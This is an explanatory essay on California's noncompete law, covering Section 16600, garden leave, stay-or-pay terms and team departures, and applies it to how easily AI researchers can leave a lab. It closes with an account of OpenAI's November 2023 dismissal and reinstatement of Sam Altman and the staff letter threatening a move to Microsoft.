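# California's noncompete ban and how easily AI researchers can leave

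## Noncompetes, trade secrets and why a board fears losing its staff

In most companies the board of directors appoints the chief executive and can vote to dismiss them. But the board may be unable to use this power if the staff side with the chief executive and can easily find work elsewhere. The best-known case is OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

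One explanation is employment law. California voids noncompetes, the contract terms that bar a former employee from working for a competitor, so a researcher there can resign from one AI company and start at a rival almost at once. As Altman returned to OpenAI, Vanham and Gordon (2023) argued in *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California* that this law had made the staff's threat to leave possible, and that a similar revolt at a French or Chinese AI company would have failed. Whether they were right depends on what a noncompete does for an employer.

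### What the board controls

The directors of an AI company control its offices, bank accounts, name, and contracts with customers and suppliers of computing power. They also control the weights of its models, the billions of numbers that training produces and that a model needs to run. They choose the chief executive, but they can't stop the people who know how to train the next model from resigning.

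At OpenAI the directors' legal powers are unusually wide. OpenAI's founding papers of December 2015 set it up as a nonprofit without stock, so it had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research on a larger scale, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure* the nonprofit has governed and controlled the subsidiary ever since. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onward and reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of the profits. That claim didn't give Microsoft control, so in 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, their biggest investor.

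OpenAI announced a new structure on October 28, 2025. Its for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. At closing, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of that company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Later fundraising may have changed these stakes. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one such round.

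The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, rather than through its 26 percent equity stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that the Foundation could sell all its equity and still control the company's board. Under a signed agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), Class N stock gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The stock also requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before selling material assets or changing its mission. Separately, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

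The same agreement requires the company to supply the nonprofit with staff, free of charge, where the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The agreement doesn't bind the employees, any of whom could resign rather than take the assignment. OpenAI also agreed to keep both its headquarters in California, as far as the mission and the directors' duties allow, and to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to move either of them out of the state, so California's employment law will probably continue to govern much of its staff.

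### The terms of leaving

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. How soon a researcher at one frontier lab can start at another depends first on whether she promised to stay.

Most American employees made no such promise. Their employment is *at-will*, meaning either side may end it at any time without cause. The *California Code, Labor Code*, published by FindLaw, makes this the default for any job without a fixed term. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, says in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that either side can end such a job with or without notice, although the statute's phrase "on notice to the other" might suggest a waiting period. An at-will researcher can resign one day and start a new job the next.

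A *notice period* is how long a contract requires an employee to remain employed after resigning. With three months' notice, a researcher who resigns on March 1 cannot join another lab until June.

Her employer may not want her near its code during those months, and may put her on *garden leave*, in which she is still an employee and still draws her pay but does no work and may not join anyone else. The same researcher then spends March, April and May at home on her old salary. The law firm Krieg DeVault quotes an Illinois statute that keeps such clauses outside the definition of a noncompete, since the employee "remains employed by the employer and receives compensation" throughout. (Massachusetts law attaches the name to something different, a restriction after the job has ended during which the employer pays at least half the salary. That is a noncompete with wages, and it belongs under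 the other heading.)

A *noncompete* bars a former employee from working for a competitor, or starting one, for a set time after employment ends. A researcher with a twelve-month noncompete who leaves in March might be able to teach at a university, but she cannot join a rival lab until the following March. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a broader definition in its nationwide ban, which is no longer in federal regulations. That definition also covered terms that penalize a worker for taking a new job or have the effect of preventing it. The FTC's 2023 proposal classified a clause by how it functions, whatever its title. Under that test, an ordinary promise to keep secrets or to leave the old firm's customers alone is generally not a noncompete, because the worker can still take the new job.

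A *nonsolicitation clause* is a promise not to recruit former colleagues or approach former customers. A researcher who has signed one may join a rival but may not ask her old team to come too. This matters for a team move, in which a group of employees leaves together for one competitor. IPWatchdog's *Eight Tips to Protect Your Trade Secrets with Effective Restrictive Covenant Agreements* (2019) recommends the clause to employers partly because it gives them another ground for a lawsuit: "give yourself as many potential claims as possible".

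Trade secret protection does not depend on a contract clause. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal definition in the U.S. Code covers formulas, methods, processes and computer code, whether or not anyone has written them down. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using such information by improper means or in breach of a duty, and it does not require stealing a file. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for the federal circuit that includes California, states that facts an employee has memorized can qualify, though it treats her personal skills separately. A researcher who rebuilds her old lab's unpublished training recipe from memory at a new lab may therefore be liable, but she should not be liable simply for being good at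 training models. A court may find it hard to separate the recipe from the skill.

Employers impose restrictions like these mainly on senior executives, people with access to confidential information, and people with ties to important customers, suppliers or colleagues, according to CMS's *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave*. Almost every researcher at a frontier lab has access to confidential information.

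### Blocking a job and compelling work

These tools affect where a departing researcher goes, when she gets there and what she may use on arrival, but none of them can make her keep working for the employer she is leaving. Courts in the English and American tradition will not order a person to carry out a promise to work, a remedy lawyers call specific performance. California has this rule in statute. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists "an obligation to render personal service" first among the obligations that no court can specifically enforce. The second is the obligation to employ somebody, so a dismissed chief executive cannot get a court to enforce a promise to employ him.

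Courts will sometimes forbid the person to work for someone else. The classic case is *Lumley v. Wagner*, an 1852 English decision summarized in Casemine's *Enforcement of Negative Covenants in Personal Service Contracts*. Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only for Benjamin Lumley at Her Majesty's Theatre, then planned to sing at Covent Garden. The Lord Chancellor held that he could not make her sing for Lumley but could stop her singing at Covent Garden. California has a narrow version of the same remedy. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3423* makes an exception for written contracts for services of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character". A star researcher might meet that description, but an at-will researcher has not promised to stay and so does not break a promise by leaving.

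Such an order can be worth little to the employer. *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) describes a California example. Rick Barry was under contract to the San Francisco Warriors when he signed to play for Oakland in the 1967–68 season. A court barred him from playing for Oakland, but he sat out the season rather than return to the Warriors. The trial court found that the Warriors would have taken in about $750,000 at the gate with Barry on the team, instead of roughly $346,000, yet it refused to award them damages. The order protected the Warriors only from losing further ticket sales to a rival with Barry in its lineup.

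In Krawiec and Oman's simplified example, Barry's season is worth $400 to the Warriors, playing it would cost him $500 in everything he dislikes about the job, and the ban on playing for Oakland costs him $300. He sits out because losing $300 is better than losing $500, and the Warriors are $400 worse off. But if playing for Oakland is worth $1,000 to him, the ban has nearly the same effect as an order to work, because sitting out would cost him more than playing for the Warriors. He would then pay up to $500 to be free of the contract.

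This second case is the serious argument that a noncompete could protect a board. But a noncompete can keep people from leaving only by making it cost them more to leave than to stay, and some people can bear a high cost. Krawiec and Oman observe that most workers cannot afford to go long without work, but many highly paid ones can. Senior AI researchers are closer to Barry in this respect than to the average employee, though many people at a lab are not rich.

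A noncompete can delay researchers from joining a competitor, but it can't stop them from resigning. If several hundred researchers resign and spend a year at home, the lab's next model will be as late as if they had all gone to a competitor. The noncompete only prevents them from speeding up the competitor's model. That is useful to a firm that loses three people a month to a rival, but much less useful to a board that fears having nobody left to run the company.

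Krawiec and Oman think the law should change to let courts order an employee to keep working for up to a year, if the employee has agreed to this in writing and has roughly as much bargaining power as the employer. Even this rule would not cover at-will staff. They note that the military is the only American employer with a robust right to hold people to their work, since it can lock up a soldier who quits.

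### The cost of exit

The *cost of exit* is everything an employee gives up or risks by leaving. She may be barred for weeks or months from doing the work she is good at. This idle time is separate from lost pay, because garden leave continues her salary while an unpaid noncompete does not. She may forfeit equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that she would have received by staying. She also risks being sued over trade secrets or recruiting, which is expensive and unpleasant even if she wins. Her skills also go out of date, quickly in a field where methods change within months.

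A new employer can match a researcher's salary, replace lost shares and pay legal fees, but it cannot give back a year away from research. A long noncompete or garden leave may therefore deter someone who would leave whatever the financial loss.

Unvested shares in a thriving lab give a researcher a strong reason to stay. If she expects most of her colleagues to leave, that reason is weaker, because the shares may soon be worth little. What each person expects to lose by leaving therefore depends partly on what she thinks the others will do.

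A threat to leave is *credible* when the other side believes it because the person making it would not lose too much by leaving. Signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice, so a board has to ask whether the signatories would actually give up their salary and shares if it refused their demands. They are more likely to do so if they already have another job offer. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff had "significantly increased the credibility" of their threat (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). An enforceable noncompete would have had the opposite effect by keeping them from taking that job for a time. It would have made the threat harder to believe, but the departure would have been just as damaging if the staff had gone through with it.

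## California's Section 16600: what it voids and what it leaves

California courts won't enforce a noncompete against an ordinary employee, so an employer can't use one to make it harder for her to leave. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024), any contract that keeps a person out of a lawful line of work is void "to that extent", unless one of a few exceptions applies. The rest of the contract remains in force. A researcher whose employment agreement contains a noncompete still has her salary and shares, and she must still protect the lab's trade secrets.

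### The rule from 1872 to *Edwards*

California courts originally followed the common law and enforced promises not to compete if the terms were reasonable. Most American states still enforce such promises for a reasonable time and within a reasonable area, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The California legislature abandoned the common law rule in 1872 with section 1673 of its Civil Code. As the California Supreme Court recounted in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.* (2020), the drafters complained that recent decisions had allowed restraints to a "dangerous extent", and cited two cases in which judges had upheld promises not to run competing boats. In 1941 the legislature moved the section's wording, almost unchanged, to section 16600.

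The drafters may not have meant to void every restraint, since they also approved of two decisions that had applied the reasonableness test. But the courts became strict with promises that kept people out of their line of work. In 1899 the state's supreme court ruled that a man who had sold his stock in an advertising company was not bound by his promise to stay out of bill posting. In 1916 it struck down a clause in a sale of foundry company stock that set a $5,000 penalty for competing. The judges did not ask in either case whether the terms were fair.

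The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors, later read an exception into the statute for clauses that shut a person out of only a small part of the market. Lawyers came to call such a clause a "narrow restraint". The California Supreme Court did not rule on this exception until 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*.

Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had required him to sign a noncompetition agreement when it hired him. According to Past Paper Hero's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*, a summary for law students, the agreement barred Edwards, once he left, from serving certain recent clients for 18 months, soliciting certain clients of his office for 12 months, or recruiting Andersen's staff for 18 months. In 2002 Andersen was selling parts of its tax practice to the bank HSBC, which offered Edwards a job on condition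 that he sign a "Termination of Non-compete Agreement". Under it, Andersen would release him from the noncompete, and he would give up his legal claims against Andersen.

Edwards refused. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), he was mainly worried about losing his right to indemnification, which required Andersen to cover his costs if somebody sued him over his work there. The dispute was about releasing him from a clause that was void anyway, but Andersen then dismissed him and withheld his severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

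Edwards sued Andersen for interfering with his prospects at HSBC. The trial judge ruled that the agreement was a valid narrow restraint, since Edwards could still do tax work for anybody who had not been a client. The California Court of Appeal reversed in 2006 and held that the Ninth Circuit had misapplied California law. The state's supreme court agreed, holding that an employer can't use a contract to keep a former employee out of his profession, even partly, unless a statutory exception applies. The justices wrote that if the legislature had wanted to ban only unreasonable restraints, "it could have included language to that effect". Burnham Brown (2008), a law firm, notes that the practical ground for the ruling was that the agreement stopped Edwards from working as an accountant for any of Andersen's former clients in Los Angeles.

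An AI lab could have benefited from the narrow-restraint exception. A clause barring a researcher from joining five named rivals would leave her free to work in nearly all of the labor market, including banks, universities and other software companies. But because only a few companies train frontier models, it would rule out almost every job she was likely to want. *Edwards* makes that clause void in California.

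The court has been less strict about restraints between companies than about restraints on employees. In *Ixchel*, the drug company Biogen had made a business partner end its collaboration with Ixchel, a smaller rival, and promise not to develop similar drugs with anyone else. The justices held that a restraint between two businesses is void only if it is unreasonable, which depends on whether it harms competition more than it helps. They left the rule in *Edwards* alone, explaining that it rested on a policy of letting employees change jobs.

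### The laws of 2024

Two laws that took effect on January 1, 2024 did more to raise employers' risk than to change the rule on noncompetes. A void noncompete can still help an employer if the employee doesn't know it is void or can't afford to challenge it in court. Before 2024, an employer had fairly little to lose by leaving one in its standard contract.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023) made it unlawful to include a noncompete clause in an employment contract. The bill created section 16600.1, which gave employers until February 14, 2024 to tell current employees, and anyone who had worked for them after January 1, 2022, that their noncompetes were void. Each person had to get an individual written notice by mail and by email. An employer that broke these rules committed an act of unfair competition, for which public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. The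 bill also wrote *Edwards* into section 16600 itself, which now voids employee noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored", so a court would have to get around that text to allow narrow restraints again.

SB 699 added *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, which makes a void contract unenforceable wherever and whenever the parties signed it. An employer may not try to enforce such a contract even if the employee worked outside California. Employees, former employees and job applicants can sue for an injunction, their actual losses, or both. If they win, the employer must also pay their legal fees, but the section doesn't let a winning employer recover its fees.

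In principle, this would help a researcher who signed a twelve-month noncompete in another state and then took a job in San Francisco. But judges in other states do not always accept that California law applies.

The governor approved AB 1076 on October 13, 2023, five weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but neither law was in force yet during that dispute. OpenAI's employees did not need them, because *Edwards* had settled 15 years earlier that a noncompete could not stop them from joining a competitor.

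### Founders, partners and engineers

A noncompete is valid in California if it comes with the sale of a business. Section 16601 covers a person who sells a company's goodwill, meaning its reputation and customer relationships, and an owner who disposes of all of their ownership interest. The exception exists because a buyer would pay much less for a company if the seller could open an identical one the next day. Section 16602 applies a similar rule to partners when they leave a partnership or it dissolves, and section 16602.5 does the same for members of a limited liability company (LLC).

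Suppose a frontier lab buys a San Francisco startup that makes AI coding tools, and a founder who owns half the company sells all her shares for $40 million. In the sale agreement, she promises not to carry on a similar business for three years. A California court can enforce that promise, but only in the area where the startup did business and only while the buyer continues the business there. Software sold online may have customers almost everywhere, so the limit on area might not narrow her promise much.

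An engineer at the same startup joined a year before the sale and owns no shares. The lab offers him a job with a three-year noncompete. He has sold nothing, so the exception does not apply and the clause is void. He can resign the following week and join a competitor, but the founder who hired him must first wait for the founder's own noncompete to expire.

Many engineers at startups hold a few shares, which complicates this. In *Vacco Industries v. Van Den Berg* (1992), a state appeal court enforced a noncompete against a senior executive who had sold a stake of only about 3 percent. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), another refused to enforce one where an employer had made a doctor buy stock to get around section 16600. An engineer with a tenth of a percent and no part in running the company looks much more like an employee than a seller. The exception also doesn't cover an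 employee who sells some of her shares to an outside investor and keeps her job, because she has not disposed of her whole interest.

The courts read the exceptions narrowly even for real owners. In *Ixchel*, the justices cited a 1970 case about an accounting partner who had left his firm. The firm could bar him from similar work where the partnership had practiced, but a ban on serving its former clients anywhere would have been void.

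### Promises not to recruit colleagues

A California lab cannot stop a researcher from leaving, and it isn't clear that it can stop her from taking her team with her.

The older authority favors the employer. In *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), a state appeal court enforced a former executive's promise not to raid his old company's staff. According to vLex's *Recent California Cases Invalidate Employee Non-Solicitation Provisions*, the court saw the promise as a limited restriction that hardly affected anyone's mobility and helped keep the workforce stable. The executive couldn't approach his former colleagues, but they could still apply to the competitor themselves.

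In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018), the court reached the opposite result. Both companies supplied hospitals with travel nurses for temporary posts. Four of AMN's recruiters moved to Aya, and AMN sued. According to Midpage's *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya*, each had promised not to solicit any AMN employee for at least a year after leaving. The nurses were AMN employees, so the clause stopped the recruiters from recruiting many of the people they would normally deal with. The court held the clause void under section 16600, barred AMN from enforcing it against its former California employees, and made AMN pay the other side's legal fees.

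Snell & Wilmer's *California Court of Appeal Finds Employee Non-Solicitation Agreement Unenforceable* points out that the employees in *AMN* were recruiters by trade. An AI researcher can do her job at a new lab without recruiting her old colleagues, so on a narrow reading *AMN* would not help her. But the court also questioned whether *Loral* was still good law after *Edwards*, since *Loral* depended on the clause being reasonable and *Edwards* had rejected the reasonableness test. Greenberg Traurig's *California Appellate Court's Expansive Opinion Creates Doubt Over Employee Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2018) notes that the court did not resolve the issue. The supreme court has not settled it either. Edwards's contract had a ban on recruiting staff, but he didn't challenge it, so the justices did not rule on it.

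Since 2024, an employer that tries to enforce one of these clauses commits a civil violation if a court finds the clause void, and the employee can recover her legal fees. A lab that relies on *Loral* therefore risks this liability if the case is no longer good law.

AMN also sought the same protection through a confidentiality agreement that defined even its employees' names as confidential. The court rejected this too, holding that information that isn't a trade secret can't justify a restraint after the job ends. Aya also already knew many of the nurses, who commonly registered with several agencies. An AI lab would have similar trouble protecting its researchers' names, many of which appear on published papers.

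### Making people pay to leave

An employer can attach a financial penalty to a move instead of forbidding it. The leading California case is *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), in which a company stopped paying a retired employee's pension after he took a job with a competitor. The pension term did not forbid him to work there, but the California Supreme Court held it void because losing the pension for competing restrained him from a lawful business.

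Unlike the pension condition in *Muggill*, ordinary vesting doesn't depend on where the employee goes next. A researcher whose shares vest over four years loses the unvested part if she leaves, whether she joins a rival lab, teaches mathematics or retires. That loss isn't a penalty for competing, though it can be very large and is probably a stronger restraint on AI researchers than anything else their employers may lawfully use. If the lab let shares continue to vest for everyone who left except those who joined a competitor, that condition would be much closer to the one in *Muggill*.

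Employers can also lend or advance money to employees and ask for it back when they leave. A California Legislature analysis includes the argument that these "stay-or-pay" terms are a fairer substitute for noncompetes, since they apply only until the employer has recovered its investment. It also includes the objection that they make workers pay for basic training and limit their bargaining power.

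In 2025 the legislature banned most such terms in section 16608, for contracts from January 1, 2026 onward. The governor approved an amendment, AB 1697, on September 30, 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), the ban applies only to contracts entered into on or after January 1, 2027. The amendment took effect immediately, made the earlier version inoperative for all of 2026 and made any pending claim under it moot. A researcher who signed in 2026 can't rely on section 16608, but Rosenquist warns employers in *California's TRAP Reset* that the researcher might challenge the contract on other grounds.

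For contracts signed from 2027, an employer may not impose a penalty, fee or debt on a worker for leaving. An employer that does so owes the worker at least $5,000 plus legal fees. The law makes an exception for discretionary payments such as signing bonuses, which matters to AI labs because they use large ones. To qualify, the employer must put the repayment terms in a separate agreement, give the worker at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and charge no interest. The retention period can't exceed two years, and the debt must shrink as the period runs. The worker must also have the option of receiving the money at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.

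Suppose a lab pays a researcher a $400,000 signing bonus with a two-year retention period, and she resigns after 15 months. Nine of the 24 months remain, so she owes that share of the bonus, or $150,000. That might keep her at the lab if she has no other offer, but a competitor that badly wants her will probably pay it.

### Agreements between employers

Employers can also limit a researcher's choices without asking her to sign anything, by agreeing not to hire each other's employees. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach each other's employees with job offers. The companies settled and gave up the practice. Their engineers then brought a class action, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay, and in 2015 a federal judge approved a $415 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel.

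The engineers' claims rested on antitrust law, which remains the main legal risk for companies that make such agreements. SB 763, one of the recent California statutes listed in *New Laws 2026*, lets prosecutors seek civil penalties of up to $1 million when a company violates the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. Section 16600 may also apply, because since 2024 it has covered contracts that restrain someone who is not a party to them, such as an engineer whose employer has secretly made such an agreement with another company.

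A narrower agreement is harder to judge, such as a promise by an AI lab's largest investor, in the investment contract, not to hire the lab's staff. The lab would cite *Ixchel*, call the promise a reasonable term of a genuine business partnership, and argue that no investor should be able to buy a stake and then hire away the staff. The employees would answer that the promise restrains them rather than the investor's business, and that the legislature extended section 16600 to such contracts in 2024. The employees' argument seems stronger after that amendment, but it is less certain than the rule in *Edwards*. Even if the promise were valid, it would bind only that investor, and the staff could go to any other lab.

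### Garden leave

Garden leave is harder to classify than a noncompete because it occurs before the job ends, and section 16600 is strictest about restrictions that apply afterwards.

An employer may clearly tell an employee to stay home on full pay, and while she accepts this she can't also work for a competitor. In *Techno-Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a state appeal court held that section 16600 does not protect employees who compete with their employer while they still work for it. Paying an employee also clearly doesn't validate a restriction that starts after the job ends. *Edwards* eliminated the reasonableness test for employees, so a paid noncompete of the Massachusetts kind would be void in California.

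California's courts do not appear to have decided whether a contract can hold a resigning employee to months of garden leave that she doesn't want. A lab would argue that garden leave is only a long notice period, and that every employee owes loyalty until her last day. The researcher would reply that the lab has no work for her and is paying only to keep her out of the market, so the clause is in effect a noncompete. Her argument better fits the policy behind *Edwards*, though a judge might hesitate to call a few months on full salary a restraint.

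The clause would also be hard to enforce, even if it were valid. Suppose a researcher's contract requires three months' notice, but she resigns on March 1 and starts at a rival on March 2. The lab has a complaint only if it has already given up at-will employment on her side, since an at-will employee owes no notice. She has broken her contract, but the job is over, and no court can order her back because California does not compel personal service. If the lab asks a judge to keep her away from the rival until June, it is asking for a restraint on a former employee, which section 16600 voids. The narrow exception for people with unique talents might help the lab with a star who had signed for a fixed term, but hardly with several hundred staff.

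The lab's remaining remedy is damages, but it would have to show what it lost because she did not work in March, April and May, when it had planned to give her no work. It could try to avoid having to prove a loss by writing into the contract a fixed sum that anyone who leaves early must pay. Section 16608 probably forbids this for contracts signed from 2027 on, because its definition of a penalty includes damages that the parties have fixed in advance.

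Fixed-term contracts give employers more protection against poaching. Seyfarth Shaw's guide describes a late 2021 ruling in which the Court of Appeal upheld an injunction against a company that had solicited a competitor's executives during their fixed terms. The court recognized the policy behind section 16600 but gave more weight to the "stability and predictability" of such contracts. A lab could therefore hire researchers for two years at a time and sue a rival that lured them away early. But it could no longer dismiss them at will, and it would have to persuade people with several other offers to sign. Without a fixed term, garden leave in California is in practice an offer of pay that the employee can decline.

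### Leaving together

At-will employees may resign without notice, even if 50 of them do so on the same afternoon. The limits on a team move apply to what people do before they resign and what they take with them.

Employees owe their employer loyalty until they leave. They may look for other jobs and make plans, but they may not work for a competitor in secret. In *Purolator Prods., Inc. v. Torite Indus., Inc.* (1969), the Ninth Circuit upheld damages that included the salaries an employer had paid to staff who were secretly competing with it.

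Officers and directors owe more because they are fiduciaries, who must put the company's interests ahead of their own while they hold office. The standard case is the California Supreme Court's *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen* (1966). Judson Glen was president of Bancroft-Whitney, a law publisher in San Francisco, when he agreed to join a competitor, Matthew Bender, and help it build a western division. According to Past Paper Hero's *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen*, he and Bender used inside information to choose whom to recruit and approached more than 20 of Bancroft-Whitney's officers, directors and trained employees. More than 15 left without notice, starting in mid-December 1961.

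The court held that Glen had breached his duty by passing on confidential salary information, misleading his own company about the danger, and helping to recruit its staff while he was still its president. LexPlug's *Bancroft-Whitney Co. v. Glen* adds that a competitor, such as the hiring company, is also liable for unfair competition if it knowingly takes part in the officer's breach and benefits from it.

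Officers below the rank of president also run this risk. In the California Court of Appeal's *GAB Business Services, Inc. v. Lindsey & Newsom Claim Services, Inc.* (2000), an insurance-claims firm accused one of its regional vice-presidents, Randy Neal, of arranging for 17 key employees to resign together and follow him to a competitor. A jury found for Neal and his new employer, but the appeal court reversed on the claims of disloyalty and unfair competition because the trial judge should have told the jury that Neal was a fiduciary as a matter of law.

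It therefore matters a good deal whether the organizer of a walkout is still an officer. A head of research who is an officer of the lab and quietly places her team with a competitor is in Glen's position. Once a board dismisses a chief executive, he no longer has a duty to keep the staff together. He can recruit his old colleagues the next morning, provided he did not begin before his dismissal and uses no trade secrets.

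The hiring company has wide protection. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that an employer can't sue a competitor merely for soliciting or hiring its at-will employees. The employer has to prove that the competitor induced them to leave through an "independently wrongful act", meaning something unlawful in itself, such as fraud or trade-secret theft. Offering more money is not enough. The court quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1918 that the opposite rule "would put an end to any kind of competition".

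The defendants in *Reeves* still lost, because of how they left. Daniel Hanlon and Colin Greene were lawyers at an immigration firm in Los Angeles County. For more than five months they took client details from its database, covering 2,200 names, and stirred up discontent among its staff. On about June 30, 1999 they resigned without notice. Greene had first erased large numbers of the firm's computer files, and they left no list of pending cases or deadlines. That evening they began offering jobs to key employees. Nine people left the firm within 60 days, and six of them joined Hanlon and Greene's new firm. Hanlon and Greene made the offers only after resigning, but they still lost because the judges accepted that their earlier wrongdoing was partly meant to break up the staff.

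The trial judge put the firm's total losses at $182,180, but a prior agreement between the parties capped the award at $150,000. Most of the losses came from losing clients. For the loss of employees, the firm recovered $20,009, the amount it spent on recruiting replacements beyond its usual costs. The supreme court affirmed the judgment in August 2004, more than five years after the lawyers walked out.

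## OpenAI, November 2023: the threat to leave for Microsoft

A court judgment five years later is little use to a board that may lose its staff within a week. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday, after nearly all the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The best evidence about those five days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accuses Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission with Microsoft's help. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and several participants explained their actions under oath.

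### From the dismissal to the job offers

OpenAI had six directors, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

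The directors gave almost no warning before firing Altman. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, only the night before that they wanted her as interim chief executive, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents. Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Nobody had consulted Microsoft. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

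When the directors fired Altman, they also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned by Friday night. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees about an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial.

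On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, saying that Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary within hours and could file the papers with Washington State on Monday morning. It was called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "responsible artificial intelligence". Altman replied "kk". Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. That is an average of about $32 million for each of the 770 employees.

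That weekend the directors also met with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, about a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), a live blog of the trial. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. A merger would have given the board new managers and a second group of researchers, but without one it had to persuade its existing staff to stay.

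On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati told a board member that she planned to rehire him and Brockman, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

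### The staff letter

Some of OpenAI's employees stayed up all night deciding what to do, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and dozens posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board a letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints in full.

The letter's signatories accused the directors of being unfit to oversee the company and of never giving written evidence for their allegations against Altman. They also wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". (Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner had said something like this, but even more directly.) The signatories wanted the current directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, reinstate Altman and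 Brockman, and then all resign. For the new directors, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

The signatories wrote that if the board refused, they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, but then said more firmly that they would do so "imminently". They also said Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for every OpenAI employee. Nadella had promised much less in his statement the night before, mentioning only Altman, Brockman and some unspecified colleagues.

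The number of signatures rose all day. Newsio (2023) reported 505, out of a staff it put at about 700. By 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, 738 of around 770 employees had signed, according to WIRED. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97 percent, according to people with direct knowledge quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* notes that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but OpenAI confirmed that the board had received the letter.

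Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, so Sutskever was demanding his own resignation from the board. Both still owed the company loyalty, as Judson Glen had at Bancroft-Whitney. But Glen had secretly recruited his colleagues while misleading his company, whereas the OpenAI letter was an open demand addressed to the board.

On Monday night the directors were still "prepared to test employees' willingness to quit", according to a person The Irish Times describes as having direct knowledge of the negotiations. Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's venture capital investors were exploring legal action to make the directors reverse the dismissal.

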